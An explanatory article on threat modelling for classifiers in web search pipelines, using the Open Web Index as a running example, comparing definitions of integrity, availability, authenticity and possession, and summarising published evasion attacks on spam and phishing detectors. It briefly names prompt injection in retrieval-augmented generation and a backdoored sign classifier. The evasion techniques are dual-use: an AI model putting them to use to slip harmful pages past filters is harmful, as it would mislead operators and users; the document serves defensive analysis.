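# Threat modelling for machine-learning classifiers in web search and retrieval

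## How a search pipeline uses classifiers, and what a threat model contains

A web search engine copies pages from the web, files them in an index and answers each query with a ranked list of pages from that index. Classifiers do much of the sorting. These are programs that label a page by its topic, its language, whether it is spam or whether it carries malware. Systems that fetch documents for a language model to read rely on the same components. But anyone can write a web page, and some people who do so profit from a wrong label. A publisher of fake reviews gains when the spam filter accepts them as honest, and a shopkeeper may gain when the filter labels a rival's honest page as spam.

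Threat modelling means thinking through how a system could be attacked before choosing defences. A threat model is a written statement of what the operator wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what counts as a successful attack. To write one for a search engine, the operator has to know how classifiers go wrong and where outsiders' data enters the pipeline.

### How a classifier decides, and how often it errs

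A classifier is a statistical model with adjustable numbers. In training, engineers give the model labelled examples, say 50,000 pages that reviewers marked as spam or honest, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the output matches most of the labels. In inference, the trained model gives each new page a score, such as 0.83 on a scale where 1 means certain spam. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags every page that scores above it. A false negative is a harmful page that the filter lets through, and a false positive is an honest page that it flags.

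Take an invented index that takes in 1,000,000 pages a day, of which 2% are spam. Its filter catches 95% of the spam and wrongly flags 1% of the honest pages. One day's work then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam pages | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest pages | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All pages | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The filter lets in 1,000 spam pages every day and tags 9,800 honest pages as spam. Only about 66% of the 28,800 flagged pages are spam, even though the filter's error rates are fairly low. Honest pages outnumber spam 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest pages produces many mistakes. Overall accuracy hides this problem because the filter is right about 98.9% of pages, while a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 98%.

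Moving the threshold shifts the damage from one group to the other. Suppose a lower threshold lets the filter catch 99% of spam but makes it flag 3% of honest pages. Then only 200 spam pages pass, but 29,400 honest pages are flagged, and about 40% of flagged pages are spam. Which setting is better depends on which error the operator considers worse. Both sets of figures also describe spam as it was when the filter was tested. The 95% may not hold once spammers rework their pages until they pass.

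### One page's way through the Open Web Index

Commercial search companies keep most of their pipelines private, but OpenWebSearch.EU, an EU-funded consortium of European universities and computing centres, publishes its software, data and documentation. Its Open Web Index is a store of crawled and tagged pages that others can use to build search engines. *Building an Open Index of the Web on HPC Infrastructure* (Granitzer, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the index held about 10.7 billion documents from some 75 million domains and was taking in about 20 million addresses a day. A commercial index would be roughly twenty times as large. Granitzer, who coordinates the project, adds that the index is not yet a product and has no round-the-clock operations.

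Suppose a shop in Graz publishes a page of hiking-boot reviews in German. Before the page reaches a reader, it crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data enters the operator's system from someone the operator does not control.

The first comes at discovery, before any program has read the page. The crawler, the program that fetches pages, gets the shop's address from a link on another site or from a sitemap, a list of addresses that site owners publish for crawlers. Outsiders write the links, the sitemaps and the addresses. A central component, the frontier, keeps the list of known addresses and hands them out for fetching. In 2023 the project's crawler included a classifier that sorted content into benign, malicious and adult, according to OpenWebSearch.eu's *The OpenWebSearch Hub and the Open Web Index Y1*. Al-Maamari and colleagues, whose paper appears in CERN's *Proceedings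 of 5th International Open Search Symposium #ossym2023* (2024), had assembled 116,000 labelled addresses with their page content to train and compare such classifiers. Models that saw only the address did best, with an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged items that deserve the flag with the share of items deserving the flag that the model finds. A crawler can use an address-only model to sort a link before spending time on it, but the model's whole input is a short string that the page's owner chose.

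In the same volume, Dinzinger and colleagues describe trying address classification in a twelve-hour crawl. They started from 1.37 million addresses, the vast majority benign. Their general-purpose crawler fetched only pages whose addresses looked benign, yet the classifier tagged 20.3% of the links it discovered as malicious. They concluded that crawlers without such a classifier would drift towards undesirable parts of the web. The evidence is suggestive, but it relies on the classifier's own tags, and some of the tagged links may be false positives, as in the invented index. Hendriksen, Dinzinger and colleagues write in *The Open Web Index* that the crawler also checks each link against a constantly updated exclusion list of malicious addresses.

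The crawler then fetches the page, its technical headers, and robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may fetch, all from the shop's web server. No content classifier needs to act here, but the operator is now storing data from a machine it does not control, and that machine can serve the crawler a different page from the one people see (cloaking). Another route in is a website registry, which webmasters use to interact with the frontier and send take-down requests, so the operator has to know who is making them.

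The Open Web Index pipeline starts processing the previous day's crawl at three o'clock every night, according to the project's *Daily Index Slice Creation* page. In the first step, text extraction, a parser works out the character encoding, separates the main text from menus and other page elements, and quickly guesses the language. It finds the main text by rules of thumb, so a page author's choice of layout influences what every later classifier reads. *Building an Open Web Index on EuroHPC JU Infrastructures* (Granitzer, Hayek et al., 2025) describes a parser that makes few assumptions about whether its input is well formed, because some pages are broken and others are hostile.

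Tagging turns the boot page into a row in a table. The Open Web Index's *OWI Access* page lists the columns, and they differ a good deal in where their contents come from:

- The author or the server declares the title, the structured data and the preferred address of the page.
- The pipeline computes the language code and extracts any street address with its coordinates.
- Two yes-or-no flags record whether the content may serve for web search and for developing generative AI.
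- A topic label gives one of fifteen top-level categories from Curlie, a web directory that human editors maintain.
- A further column names the collections to which the page belongs, such as the collection of legal notices and contact pages.

The list has no column for spam, adult content or malware, so a search engine that needs those tags has to compute them itself. Hendriksen and colleagues explain that the pipeline attaches the topic label the Curlie community gave to the whole domain, if there is one, without reading the page. Rewording the boot reviews would therefore not move them to another topic. But if somebody bought the shop's domain and filled it with casino pages, the old label would stay until an editor noticed.

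Other sources of labels also have limits. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* that most of the old labelled directories are defunct. Commercial tagging services restrict bulk use. Labelling 10,000 websites on VirusTotal's free tier, for example, would take 20 days. Bozzolan and colleagues instead tested openly available language models as website classifiers and found strong results on several tasks, though quality and speed depended heavily on the model and its settings.

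The Open Web Index also accepts analysis modules from outside developers, so the tagging stage is a trust boundary for code as well as text. Hendriksen and colleagues plan to test each new module on labelled benchmark data in a sandbox without internet access. The sandbox limits what a bad module can do during the test, but the test is less likely to catch a module that performs well on the benchmark and badly on a few chosen pages.

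Textbook pipelines remove duplicates before they build the index. In the Open Web Index's daily updates, however, deduplication happens on the user's side during import, according to the project's *Creating the OWI* page. If another site has copied the boot reviews, each search engine that downloads the data decides separately which copy to keep, based partly on evidence that the copying site supplies.

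Indexing produces an inverted file, which records which documents contain each word and how often. The indexer splits this file by collection and language. For pages that the operators deem important or high-quality, a language model also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. In February 2026, about 119 million documents had embeddings, roughly 1% of the index. Selecting these pages is also a classification, whatever method the operators use, and a page that isn't selected cannot appear in searches that use the embeddings to match by meaning.

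Whoever downloads the data handles ranking, display and answering. At this stage the user supplies the query and, in many search engines, clicks, which can feed back into the ranking model. Like a classifier, a ranker scores each page, but it sorts by score instead of applying a threshold. For display, the engine takes a snippet from the cleaned text, so the shop's own words appear under the search engine's name. Newer systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. The model's input then contains both the operator's instructions and the page's text, and a sentence in the page may also work as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

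### Who relies on the tags

Tags have most of their effect when users download pages from the index. The Open Web Index's *Starting Point* tutorial shows how to fetch only the German files. If the language detector had tagged the boot page as Dutch, a German search engine built this way would never receive the page, and nobody there would see an error.

Granitzer lists users beyond search: Finland's research portal Research.fi, CERN's institutional search, statistical offices that extract company data from legal notices, and developers who train language models. OpenWebSearch.eu's *The Open Web Index in a nutshell* also names detecting fake news and hate speech as a possible use. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of web pages, also publishes quality and subject labels for individual addresses and whole hosts, and hopes people will use them to train AI. One wrong label in an open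 collection can therefore reach many systems whose owners had no part in making it.

Data also flows back from users. Granitzer and colleagues describe a tool that lets users download a dataset, add annotations or embeddings, and push the result to the server. For anyone who later downloads those annotations, the earlier user is another unknown party across a trust boundary.

### What goes into a threat model

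Four terms describe most attacks on classifiers. Evasion means shaping a page so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the classifier learns something wrong. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only observe its outputs.

A threat model considers such attacks against a particular system and begins with the assets, the things worth protecting. For the invented index, these include the spam filter, the examples that trained it, the index itself and the traffic that honest sites receive from it. The operator wants them correct (integrity), reachable (availability), genuine (authenticity) and under its own control (possession). The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* gives the more common list of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality matters here too, mainly for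 the filter's inner workings, because a spammer who knew them could more easily write pages that pass the filter.

The threat model then describes what attackers want, know and can do. One plausible attacker for the invented index is the affiliate spammer, who earns a commission whenever a reader follows a product link and buys. Bevendorff and colleagues, also in the CERN volume, studied this trade on YouTube. They sent 7,392 product queries to three search services, collected the video reviews returned and judged at least a third of them to be spam or low-quality. They note that affiliate marketing has a low barrier to entry. An operator should therefore expect many attackers of modest skill and a few good ones.

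An attack vector is the route by which an attacker's action reaches the system. The spammer's obvious vector is a page, but the boot review example also showed links, sitemaps, take-down requests, clicks and pushed annotations. User reports are another vector. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of an image-sharing site, where people who report harmless pictures as violent can indirectly change the moderation model if the site trains on those reports.

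Success conditions need more care than they usually get. They should describe something an operator can measure and try to prevent, such as "a spam page stays among the first ten results for a product query for a day." If the condition is only "a spam page enters the index," the invented index suffers 1,000 successful attacks a day, and the threat model does not help set priorities. The shopkeeper who wants a rival's page flagged succeeds with one additional false positive among 9,800, which the daily totals will not reveal.

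The last part of a threat model is its assumptions: for example, that outsiders cannot write to the training set, that directory editors are honest, and that the 95% catch rate still holds. These can go out of date without anyone noticing. An operator who adds a language model that writes answers changes what a page can affect, even if the crawler and the spam filter stay the same.

Threat, vulnerability and risk mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A threat is a harm that someone could cause, such as a spammer filling the results for hiking boots with fake reviews. A vulnerability is a gap in the defences that would let it happen, such as a classifier that looks only at a page's address. *Security and Privacy* notes that such gaps often come from the design rather than a programming error, and counts relying on an unreliable model for a critical security task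 as one such design flaw. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. If a filter misses a thousand spam pages scattered over queries that nobody types, the risk is small. With the same error rate, the risk is much larger if forty of those pages answer a single popular query, because they could fill its first four pages of results.

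## What integrity, availability, authenticity and possession mean

Integrity, availability, authenticity and possession each have several definitions, and even ordinary cases fall under different properties depending on which definitions are used. Two engineers can therefore agree on every fact of an attack but classify it differently and look for different protections.

### From three properties to six

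Textbooks usually group confidentiality, integrity and availability as the "CIA triad". Many people take the definitions from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary standard of two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC (2018) defines confidentiality as keeping information out of reach of unauthorised people, organisations and processes. It defines availability as "being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity" and integrity as "accuracy and completeness". SNIA's *integrity* entry, in a storage-industry dictionary, reproduces the integrity definition. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27000*, a consultant's guide, the 2026 edition of the standard dropped most of its glossary, though ISO and IEC keep the official definitions online.

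Donn Parker, who studied computer crime at SRI International, thought three properties were too few. Parker (1995) argued for six in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, though the list is usually dated to his 1998 book. Some circles call it the Parkerian hexad, according to CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. It adds authenticity (the information is genuine and conforms to fact), possession or control (the holder has the information at their disposal) and utility (the information is useful for some purpose).

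Parker arrived at the concept of possession through thefts of small computers. The thief often wanted the machine and did not know what was on the disk, and the victim still had a backup. In these cases, nobody had read the data and the victim could still use it, but the victim was no longer its only holder.

A search pipeline mostly needs four of the six, with definitions wide enough to cover models and tags as well as stored files:

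- Integrity: data, models and decisions are whole and correct, and only authorised parties change them.
- Availability: authorised users get the service, and the pages it should return, when they need them.
- Authenticity: a thing is what it claims to be and comes from whom it claims to come from.
- Possession: the rightful holder keeps control of a thing, whether or not anyone else has read it.

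Confidentiality matters less here because the main input is public. The shop in Graz published its boot reviews for anyone to read, so they cannot be leaked. The filter's inner workings and the record of what people searched for still need full confidentiality.

Availability mostly covers utility. If a page arrives in a garbled character encoding, the index holds it but can't match it to any query, so to the person searching, the page might as well be missing. Parker also pairs utility with availability when he groups his six properties for ease of reference.

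### Parker's argument for six names

Parker assumes that if security specialists accept a loss as theirs to prevent, their list of security properties must include the one that failed. He describes six losses based on real cases and claims that exactly one property covers each. If he is right, removing any property from the list would leave a recognised loss uncovered.

| Property lost | What happened | Other property affected, by Parker's own account |
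|---|---|---|
| Availability | A saboteur removed a file's name from the computer's directories, so users could no longer open it | None |
| Utility | A computer encrypted the only copy of some valuable information, and the key was lost by accident | None |
| Integrity | A software firm delivered a payments program without its check for duplicate bills, and a client's accountant embezzled through the gap | None |
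| Authenticity | A distributor replaced an obscure publisher's name with a famous one and sold the book abroad | None |
| Confidentiality | Someone hid a radio transmitter in a cash machine and recorded customers' PINs and balances | Exclusive possession |
| Possession | Burglars took every copy of a company's master files, backups included, and demanded a ransom | Availability, until the company recovers the files |

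Two of the six cases therefore fail to meet Parker's standard. The ransom case is easy to fix by having the burglars take one copy and leave the rest. The cash machine case is harder because, as Parker concedes, anyone who learns a secret also ends the holder's exclusive possession of it, so confidentiality never fails alone. Possession can still fail without confidentiality, since a thief can take information without reading it, and that is enough to keep possession on the list. Confidentiality also belongs there because its loss needs a different remedy. A bank whose customers' PINs have leaked must issue new PINs, and recovering the recording would not help.

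The argument also depends on Parker's definitions. He takes integrity to mean wholeness, with nothing missing, so the relabelled book kept its integrity because its text was complete. Under the ISO/IEC wording, a false publisher's name is an inaccuracy, so the book lost integrity as well as authenticity. Similarly, Parker writes that the payments program would have lacked authenticity if its duplicate check had been present but had not met its specification, though few programmers would describe that fault as a lack of authenticity. His cases do show six different things going wrong, but the number of terms needed to cover them depends on how each term is defined.

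Parker also makes a practical argument for using six properties. Threat analysts typically list modification, destruction, disclosure and use. With the six properties in mind, he produced a longer list that includes misrepresenting information, repudiating it (rejecting it as untrue) and failing to use it as required. All three have clear counterparts in search. However, he also drew on more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, so it is hard to tell how much of the longer list came from the properties and how much from the cases.

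### A stolen backup that nobody can read

Suppose the operator of the invented index keeps an encrypted backup of its spam filter and training examples on a portable drive. A thief takes the drive from a courier's van. The key is in the operator's safe, and the original files are on its servers.

If a thief copies a filter's encrypted data, the operator loses exclusive possession of it. The data stays confidential because the thief can't read it. The originals are unchanged, so their integrity and authenticity are intact, and the filter keeps running, so availability and utility are unaffected. A threat model that covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability would omit the loss of possession.

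A critic can answer that if the encryption never fails, the operator has lost only a drive. If it might fail, the harm to worry about is disclosure, which is a risk to confidentiality and needs no new word. Existing vocabulary comes close to describing the situation. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007) defines a "data compromise" as an incident that exposes information to potential unauthorised access, so that disclosure, alteration or use might have occurred.

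Parker would point to extortion, because a thief can threaten a victim without opening the files. But that threat is weak if the operator still has the originals and the only key. A better reply is that the operator has already lost possession of the copy, even though its contents have not yet been disclosed. The operator can no longer delete that copy or say who has it, and if the key leaks next year, changing it will not protect the data on the stolen drive. Even so, the critic has a much stronger argument in this example.

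The concept of possession is more useful when the information isn't secret. Parker's example is software piracy, in which the publisher loses control over copies of a program and confidentiality is rarely an issue. He thinks security specialists overlooked this because governments dominated the field. A democratic government's information belongs to the public, so the only question is whether to keep it secret, while a business buys and sells information and cares who holds it. An index of public web pages is this kind of business asset, because anyone can open the pages but the collection costs a great deal to build. A domain name is another, since it is useless unless people know it. Copying a model through its public answers also counts as a loss of possession, even if the copier never sees a stored file.

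### Whether authenticity is only a kind of integrity

A definition that recurs in US government documents makes authenticity part of integrity. Parker calls this an abuse of the word, and the international standards give him some support. ISO/IEC defines authenticity separately, as the "property that an entity is what it claims to be". Cyber Policy Portal, in a paraphrase it credits to ISO, lists authenticity as something that information security may also protect, in addition to the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

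Shirey's glossary partly supports both sides. It defines authenticity separately, as the property of being genuine and able to be verified and trusted. According to the glossary, checking where data came from also depends on checking that the data is unaltered, since nobody can confirm the origin of a message that has changed on the way. It calls confidence in the source of data "source integrity", which is close to what the critics have in mind.

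Despite this dependence, integrity and authenticity are different properties. Suppose a counterfeiter copies the boot shop's site to a lookalike address, and the crawler fetches the copy without error. The operator checks for alteration by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. The checksums match because the page hasn't changed since it left the counterfeiter's server, but the page is still a fake. An operator who treats authenticity as part of integrity might well stop at the checksum and miss the forgery.

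Parker defines authenticity more broadly than ISO/IEC does, because he includes truth. If the real boot shop publishes a false review on its own page, the page is authentic by ISO/IEC's definition but not by Parker's. The narrower meaning suits a search engine better, because the operator has some chance of checking who published a page but much less chance of checking whether the review is true.

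### What machine-learning researchers mean by the same words

Researchers studying attacks against classifiers borrowed the terms "integrity" and "availability" and gave them other meanings. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks by the errors they cause. An integrity attack produces false negatives, while an availability attack produces so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

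Suppose attackers corrupt the training examples for the invented index's spam filter until it wrongly flags 30% of honest pages instead of 1%. It now flags 294,000 honest pages a day along with its usual 19,000 spam pages, so only about 6% of what it flags is spam. The operator would have to switch it off. Barreno and colleagues would call this an availability attack, even if the filter answers every request on time. An engineer who runs the servers and uses "availability" in its general security sense might see no availability problem, because the service still responds.

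A single false positive fits neither category. The shopkeeper who gets one rival's legitimate page flagged as spam hasn't caused a false negative, and the filter is as usable as before. The current taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute (AI 100-2, 2025 edition), defines an integrity violation more broadly, as making a model produce the output the attacker wants. This definition covers both the shopkeeper's attack and the spammer's.

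*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, starts closer to the security definitions. It uses integrity to mean that only authorised parties can modify the machine-learning system, and availability to mean that authorised parties can reach it. But it then files perturbation attacks under integrity, even though the attacker alters only their own input, for example by adding noise to an X-ray image, to get the answer they want. The catalogue lists seven of its eleven deliberate attacks, including perturbation, as violating no traditional rule of access or authorisation.

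Sources also classify poisoning differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues treat all poisoning as an integrity attack, including indiscriminate poisoning, which they describe as aiming for an effect like denial of service. Barreno and colleagues would call indiscriminate poisoning an availability attack. An operator who collects threats from both sources could easily list the same attack twice.

### One adult page under every definition

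Suppose an adult site words one of its pages like a children's colouring site. A family-safety classifier reads the text and tags the page as safe for children. A school's search engine, which downloads only pages with that tag, then includes the page. Nobody has altered a stored file, a training example or the model.

| Definition | Broken? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity, Shirey | No | Every stored value is as the pipeline wrote it |
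| System integrity, Shirey | Unclear | The classifier failed at its job, but nobody tampered with it |
| Correctness integrity, Shirey | Yes | The tag is inaccurate |
| Integrity, ISO/IEC | Yes | The tag is inaccurate |
| Integrity, Parker | No | Nothing is missing from the page, the model or the tag |
| Authenticity, Parker | Yes | The tag does not conform to fact |
| Authenticity, ISO/IEC | For the page only | The page passes for something else, but the tag really is the classifier's |
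| Integrity as Siva Kumar and colleagues define it | No | No unauthorised party modified the system |
| Integrity as Siva Kumar and colleagues apply it | Yes | The attacker shaped an input to get the desired answer |
| Integrity, Barreno and colleagues | Yes | A harmful page passed as harmless |
| Availability, ISO/IEC | No | The classifier and the search engine both responded on demand |
| Possession, Parker | No | The operator still controls everything it held |

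Most disagreements about integrity are about which object had to stay correct. Shirey's glossary separates data integrity, which concerns whether stored values have changed, from correctness integrity, which concerns whether the information they represent is accurate. He warns writers to define correctness integrity whenever they use it, because the term is neither well known nor precise. A classifier adds another object, the model, which produces the tag from the data.

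Integrity of data means that stored pages, labels and tags have changed only with permission. It fails if an intruder edits the database to mark as safe a page that the classifier correctly tagged as adult. Integrity of the model means that the running model is the one the operator trained and approved, and that nobody tampered with its training. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a street-sign classifier that researchers had trained with a hidden trigger. It mistook stop signs for speed limit signs only when they had a particular sticker on them. Such a model lacks integrity even before it gives a wrong answer, and it can pass every ordinary test.

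Integrity of the decision means that the tag matches the one the operator's labelling rules would give the page. The adult site damaged this kind of integrity. Checksums on the database and the model file would still match, so the operator can find the damage only by comparing tags with an independent judgement, for example by having people review a sample. The definition also requires written rules, because if the operator has never decided whether a page about breastfeeding is safe for children, neither tag on it is wrong.

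### A rule for assigning a threat to a property

Nearly all of the 10,800 wrong tags a day in the invented index are ordinary mistakes, not attacks on integrity. Siva Kumar and colleagues list unintended failures separately from attacks, as matters of "safety of the system". A threat model can make the same distinction by recording, for each threat, the asset, the state it would lose, and whose authority the attacker would bypass.

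The analyst names the asset first because "a loss of integrity" could mean an edited database or a fooled classifier, and these need different repairs. How the asset would be harmed then determines which property is threatened. The threat is to integrity if the asset would no longer be whole or correct, to availability if users could no longer reach it when they should be able to, to authenticity if it would no longer be what it is claimed to be, and to possession if its holder would no longer control it.

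Authority here includes the right to decide how a page is tagged, as well as permission to log in. The adult site was entitled to write its own page and broke no access rule. But the tagging decision belonged to the operator, and the site took it over by shaping the text to get a false tag. If the filter mislabels an honest page by accident, nobody has taken over that decision. The operator should treat the mislabelling as an error to fix, though the same weakness may well be a vulnerability that somebody will exploit later.

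One attack may damage several properties. Suppose the shopkeeper sends in false reports until the filter flags a rival's honest page. The page's tag is now wrong, which is a loss of integrity, and people searching for boots no longer find the page, which is a loss of availability. Both bypass the operator's authority over what the index shows, but each needs its own entry because the operator can correct the tag in a minute, while the page may stay missing from every search engine that has already downloaded the old index.

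The authority question also separates cases that look identical from outside. If the boot shop lets its domain expire and a casino buys it, possession is intact because the shop no longer held the domain. If the casino exploits the stale topic label to draw visitors, it threatens the label's integrity, and if it also trades under the shop's name, it threatens authenticity too. A thief could instead break into the shop's account with the domain registrar and transfer the domain to the casino. The pages and the stale label could be identical, but the thief bypassed the shop's authority over its domain, so the operator adds possession to the entry.

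## Integrity of decisions when pages are written to be mislabelled

The adult site that worded its page for children got the wrong tag without tampering with the operator's data or model. An attacker who does this needs a page that gets the label they want and still serves the purpose they published it for. For example, a fake-review page might pass the spam filter if it no longer recommended any boots, but then it would earn its publisher nothing.

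### The cheapest change that flips the label

Evasion can be stated as a search problem. The attacker starts with the page they would most like to publish, then looks for altered versions that the classifier would label as honest and that would still do the job. They choose the version that makes them lose the least. Losses include anything the attacker values, such as working time, sales or visitors who leave because the page looks odd.

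Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, put a price on each feature, meaning each measurable property that the classifier uses. If the original page has the feature values x₁, x₂ and so on, and the altered page has y₁, y₂ and so on, the cost of the alteration is:

a₁|y₁ − x₁| + a₂|y₂ − x₂| + …

Here a₁ is the cost of changing the first feature by one unit. For the fake-review page, adding "museum" costs almost nothing, while deleting "buy" may cost commissions. Earlier work had assumed the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it, and gave efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature.

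### A spam filter worked by hand

A naive Bayes spam filter is a linear classifier simple enough to calculate on paper. It starts with the odds that any page is spam and adjusts them for each word it finds. If 2% of pages are spam, the starting odds are 2 to 98, and a word that is 20 times as likely to appear in spam as in honest pages multiplies those odds by 20. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives a score called the log-odds. A score of 0 means the page is equally likely to be spam or honest, and this filter flags every page that scores above 0.

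| Evidence | Change | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of 2 to 98 | −3.89 | −3.89 |
| Three words, each 20 times likelier in spam | +8.99 | 5.10 |
| Five added words, each 3 times likelier in honest pages | −5.49 | −0.40 |

The scores are calculated from unrounded figures. Adding the five words lowers the filter's estimated chance of spam from 99.4% to 40%, so the page passes with its sales talk intact. Deleting two of the three spam words would also have worked, with a score of −0.90, but the spammer needs those words to sell the product.

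The operator could respond by lowering the threshold to −1. The five words would then no longer be enough, but the spammer could add a sixth to bring the score to −1.50. The filter would also start flagging an honest page that uses just one of the three spam words, because it scores −0.90.

The idea comes from Lowd and Meek (2005), who tested it on email in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. Both filters add up word weights, but training sets the maximum entropy filter's weights purely to separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

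Spammers who got no feedback from the filter had to guess which words would help. Random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped a little, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Common words that were also rare in spam did much better. The best lists took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

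Those two figures slightly understate how many words a spammer would need, since they come from different lists. With the list of news words, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. A spammer who had to choose one list without knowing which filter was in use would have had to plan for about 256 words.

The attack needed far fewer words if spammers could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. Thirty words were then enough against either filter. Lowd and Meek tested words by first changing a legitimate message one word at a time until the filter blocked it. Adding one word to a message that close to the threshold can flip its label, which shows whether the filter counts that word towards spam or against it.

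At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it wasn't clearly safer. Its single most legitimate-looking word supplied 63% of the reduction in spam score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests. The word counts come from 2004 email and shouldn't be expected to hold for today's web spam. If anything, web pages give spammers more room to add words, because a couple of hundred stray words look strange in a short email but few people would notice them at the foot of a long page.

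### What a real page allows

In a word filter, every feature is text the spammer can type. Other classifiers use measurements such as the length of the address, the number of scripts or the share of links that lead to other sites. A researcher can set these numbers to anything in a simulation, but an attacker has to build a page that has them.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, required each change to give a feature a value it could actually take and to leave the attack working. For example, if a site needs a script to infect its visitors, the number of scripts cannot drop to zero.

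Xu and colleagues' detector was a decision tree, which labels a site through a series of tests on its features. In their example, a site gets the label "malicious" because its value for one feature is 5, which is not above 7. An earlier test on the same path requires the value to be no more than 13, so the attacker needs a working site with a value above 7 and up to 13. Sometimes no such site exists and the attack fails. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, to cover the worst case, and found that many malicious sites could then evade it. They also found that the features most useful to an attacker were largely different from those that standard methods rank as most informative. An operator who protects only the most informative features could easily leave the ones attackers use unprotected.

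Features also depend on each other, so a change meant to hide a phishing page can make it easier to detect. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, consider a phisher who hides a long, suspicious address behind a link-shortening service. The address gets shorter, but the page's own images no longer share its root, so a detector may count them as coming from another site. It may also treat the shortening service as suspicious. In one of their tests, a detector that used only addresses caught 56% of phishing pages before this change and 84% after it.

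### Phishing detectors and attackers who work blind

*Multi-SpacePhish* is an extended version of SpacePhish, a 2022 study. Both concern detectors for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to collect passwords, and how far an attacker can get with different levels of access. Anyone can change their own page. An intruder who has broken into the detector can also tamper with the step that turns the page into numbers. An intruder with deeper access can alter those numbers after the detector has checked that they make sense. Each level takes more resources to reach than the one before, and any tampering inside the detector also damages the integrity of its data.

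Yuan and colleagues built 18 detectors from two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features. The sets were 35 properties of the address, 22 properties of the page's HTML, and all 57 together. The δPhish dataset has 5,511 honest pages and 1,012 phishing pages. They drew 2,000 of each from the other dataset, Zenodo. They ran 12 attacks on 100 phishing pages from each dataset and repeated everything 50 times with different training examples.

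The paper's low-effort attacker knows nothing about the model and never sees its output, but guesses that the length of the address and the balance of internal and external links matter. So they shorten the address, then either add 50 invisible internal links or disguise the existing ones, which takes about a dozen lines of code. The table gives the share of phishing pages that the detectors using all 57 features still caught.

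| Detector and dataset | No attack | Cheap page change | Tampering while features are computed | Tampering after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, δPhish | 86% | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| Random forest, δPhish | 95% | 77% | 86% | 0% |
| Neural network, δPhish | 95% | 84% | 82% | 4% |
| Logistic regression, Zenodo | 98% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| Random forest, Zenodo | 97% | 94% | 21% | 3% |
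| Neural network, Zenodo | 97% | 94% | 99% | 15% |

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, did badly against the low-effort attack. Yuan and colleagues included it partly because Chrome's phishing filter, which other researchers had reverse-engineered, was assumed to use it. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better, and its small loss on Zenodo could be due to chance. The abstract reports 3–10% damage from realistic attacks, which seems low given the table, where even the random forest lost 18 percentage points on δPhish.

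Breaking into the system did not always help the attacker. On the Zenodo dataset, the neural network caught more phishing pages after an attacker tampered with the feature computation than it did with no attack. The attacker could change the feature values but had to guess which ones the model relied on.

The extended study tried many more changes to the page. One added a large block of hidden content, which left the page looking the same to visitors. On δPhish, the random forest with all 57 features fell from 95% to 4%, and the one that used only HTML features fell from 95% to 0%. Many of these features are counts and ratios of page elements, so the hidden block probably swamped the suspicious ones. The abstract attributes the fall from 0.95 to 0 to attackers who change both the page and the detector's internal numbers, but the full results show that the hidden block alone caused it. An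 operator who bases a threat model on the abstract alone might think that such a collapse requires a break-in.

Changes that visitors would notice, such as new font colours, mostly had little effect. Other changes helped pages evade detection on one dataset but made detection easier on the other. When the attacker encoded the page's HTML, all three HTML-only detectors trained on δPhish caught every phishing page. On Zenodo, all three caught none when the attacker combined the same encoding with a change to the line breaks.

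Yuan and colleagues saw a similar split when they tried the hidden block on eight detectors from a competition run by security companies. Each detector gives a page a probability of being phishing. For two detectors, the average probability fell from about 0.9 to 0.02. It fell to about 0.5 for another two and barely moved for the other four.

An attacker who works blind can't tell which of these results they will get. This uncertainty is a serious problem for someone with one valuable page, but much less so for someone who publishes thousands. If a phisher put up 1,000 pages against the δPhish random forest in the table, about 50 would get through unmodified, and about 230 would get through with the low-effort change.

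### Phishing detectors and attackers who see the score

An attacker who can see the detector's score can tell whether each change to a page helps. Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo (2026) studied this case in *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, using the same two datasets and five kinds of model. Their attacker submits a page, reads the score, makes a change from a fixed list and submits the page again, stopping when the score falls below 0.1. None of the changes affects how the page looks. The researchers checked this with an earlier study's method, comparing screenshots taken before and after to confirm that they were identical.

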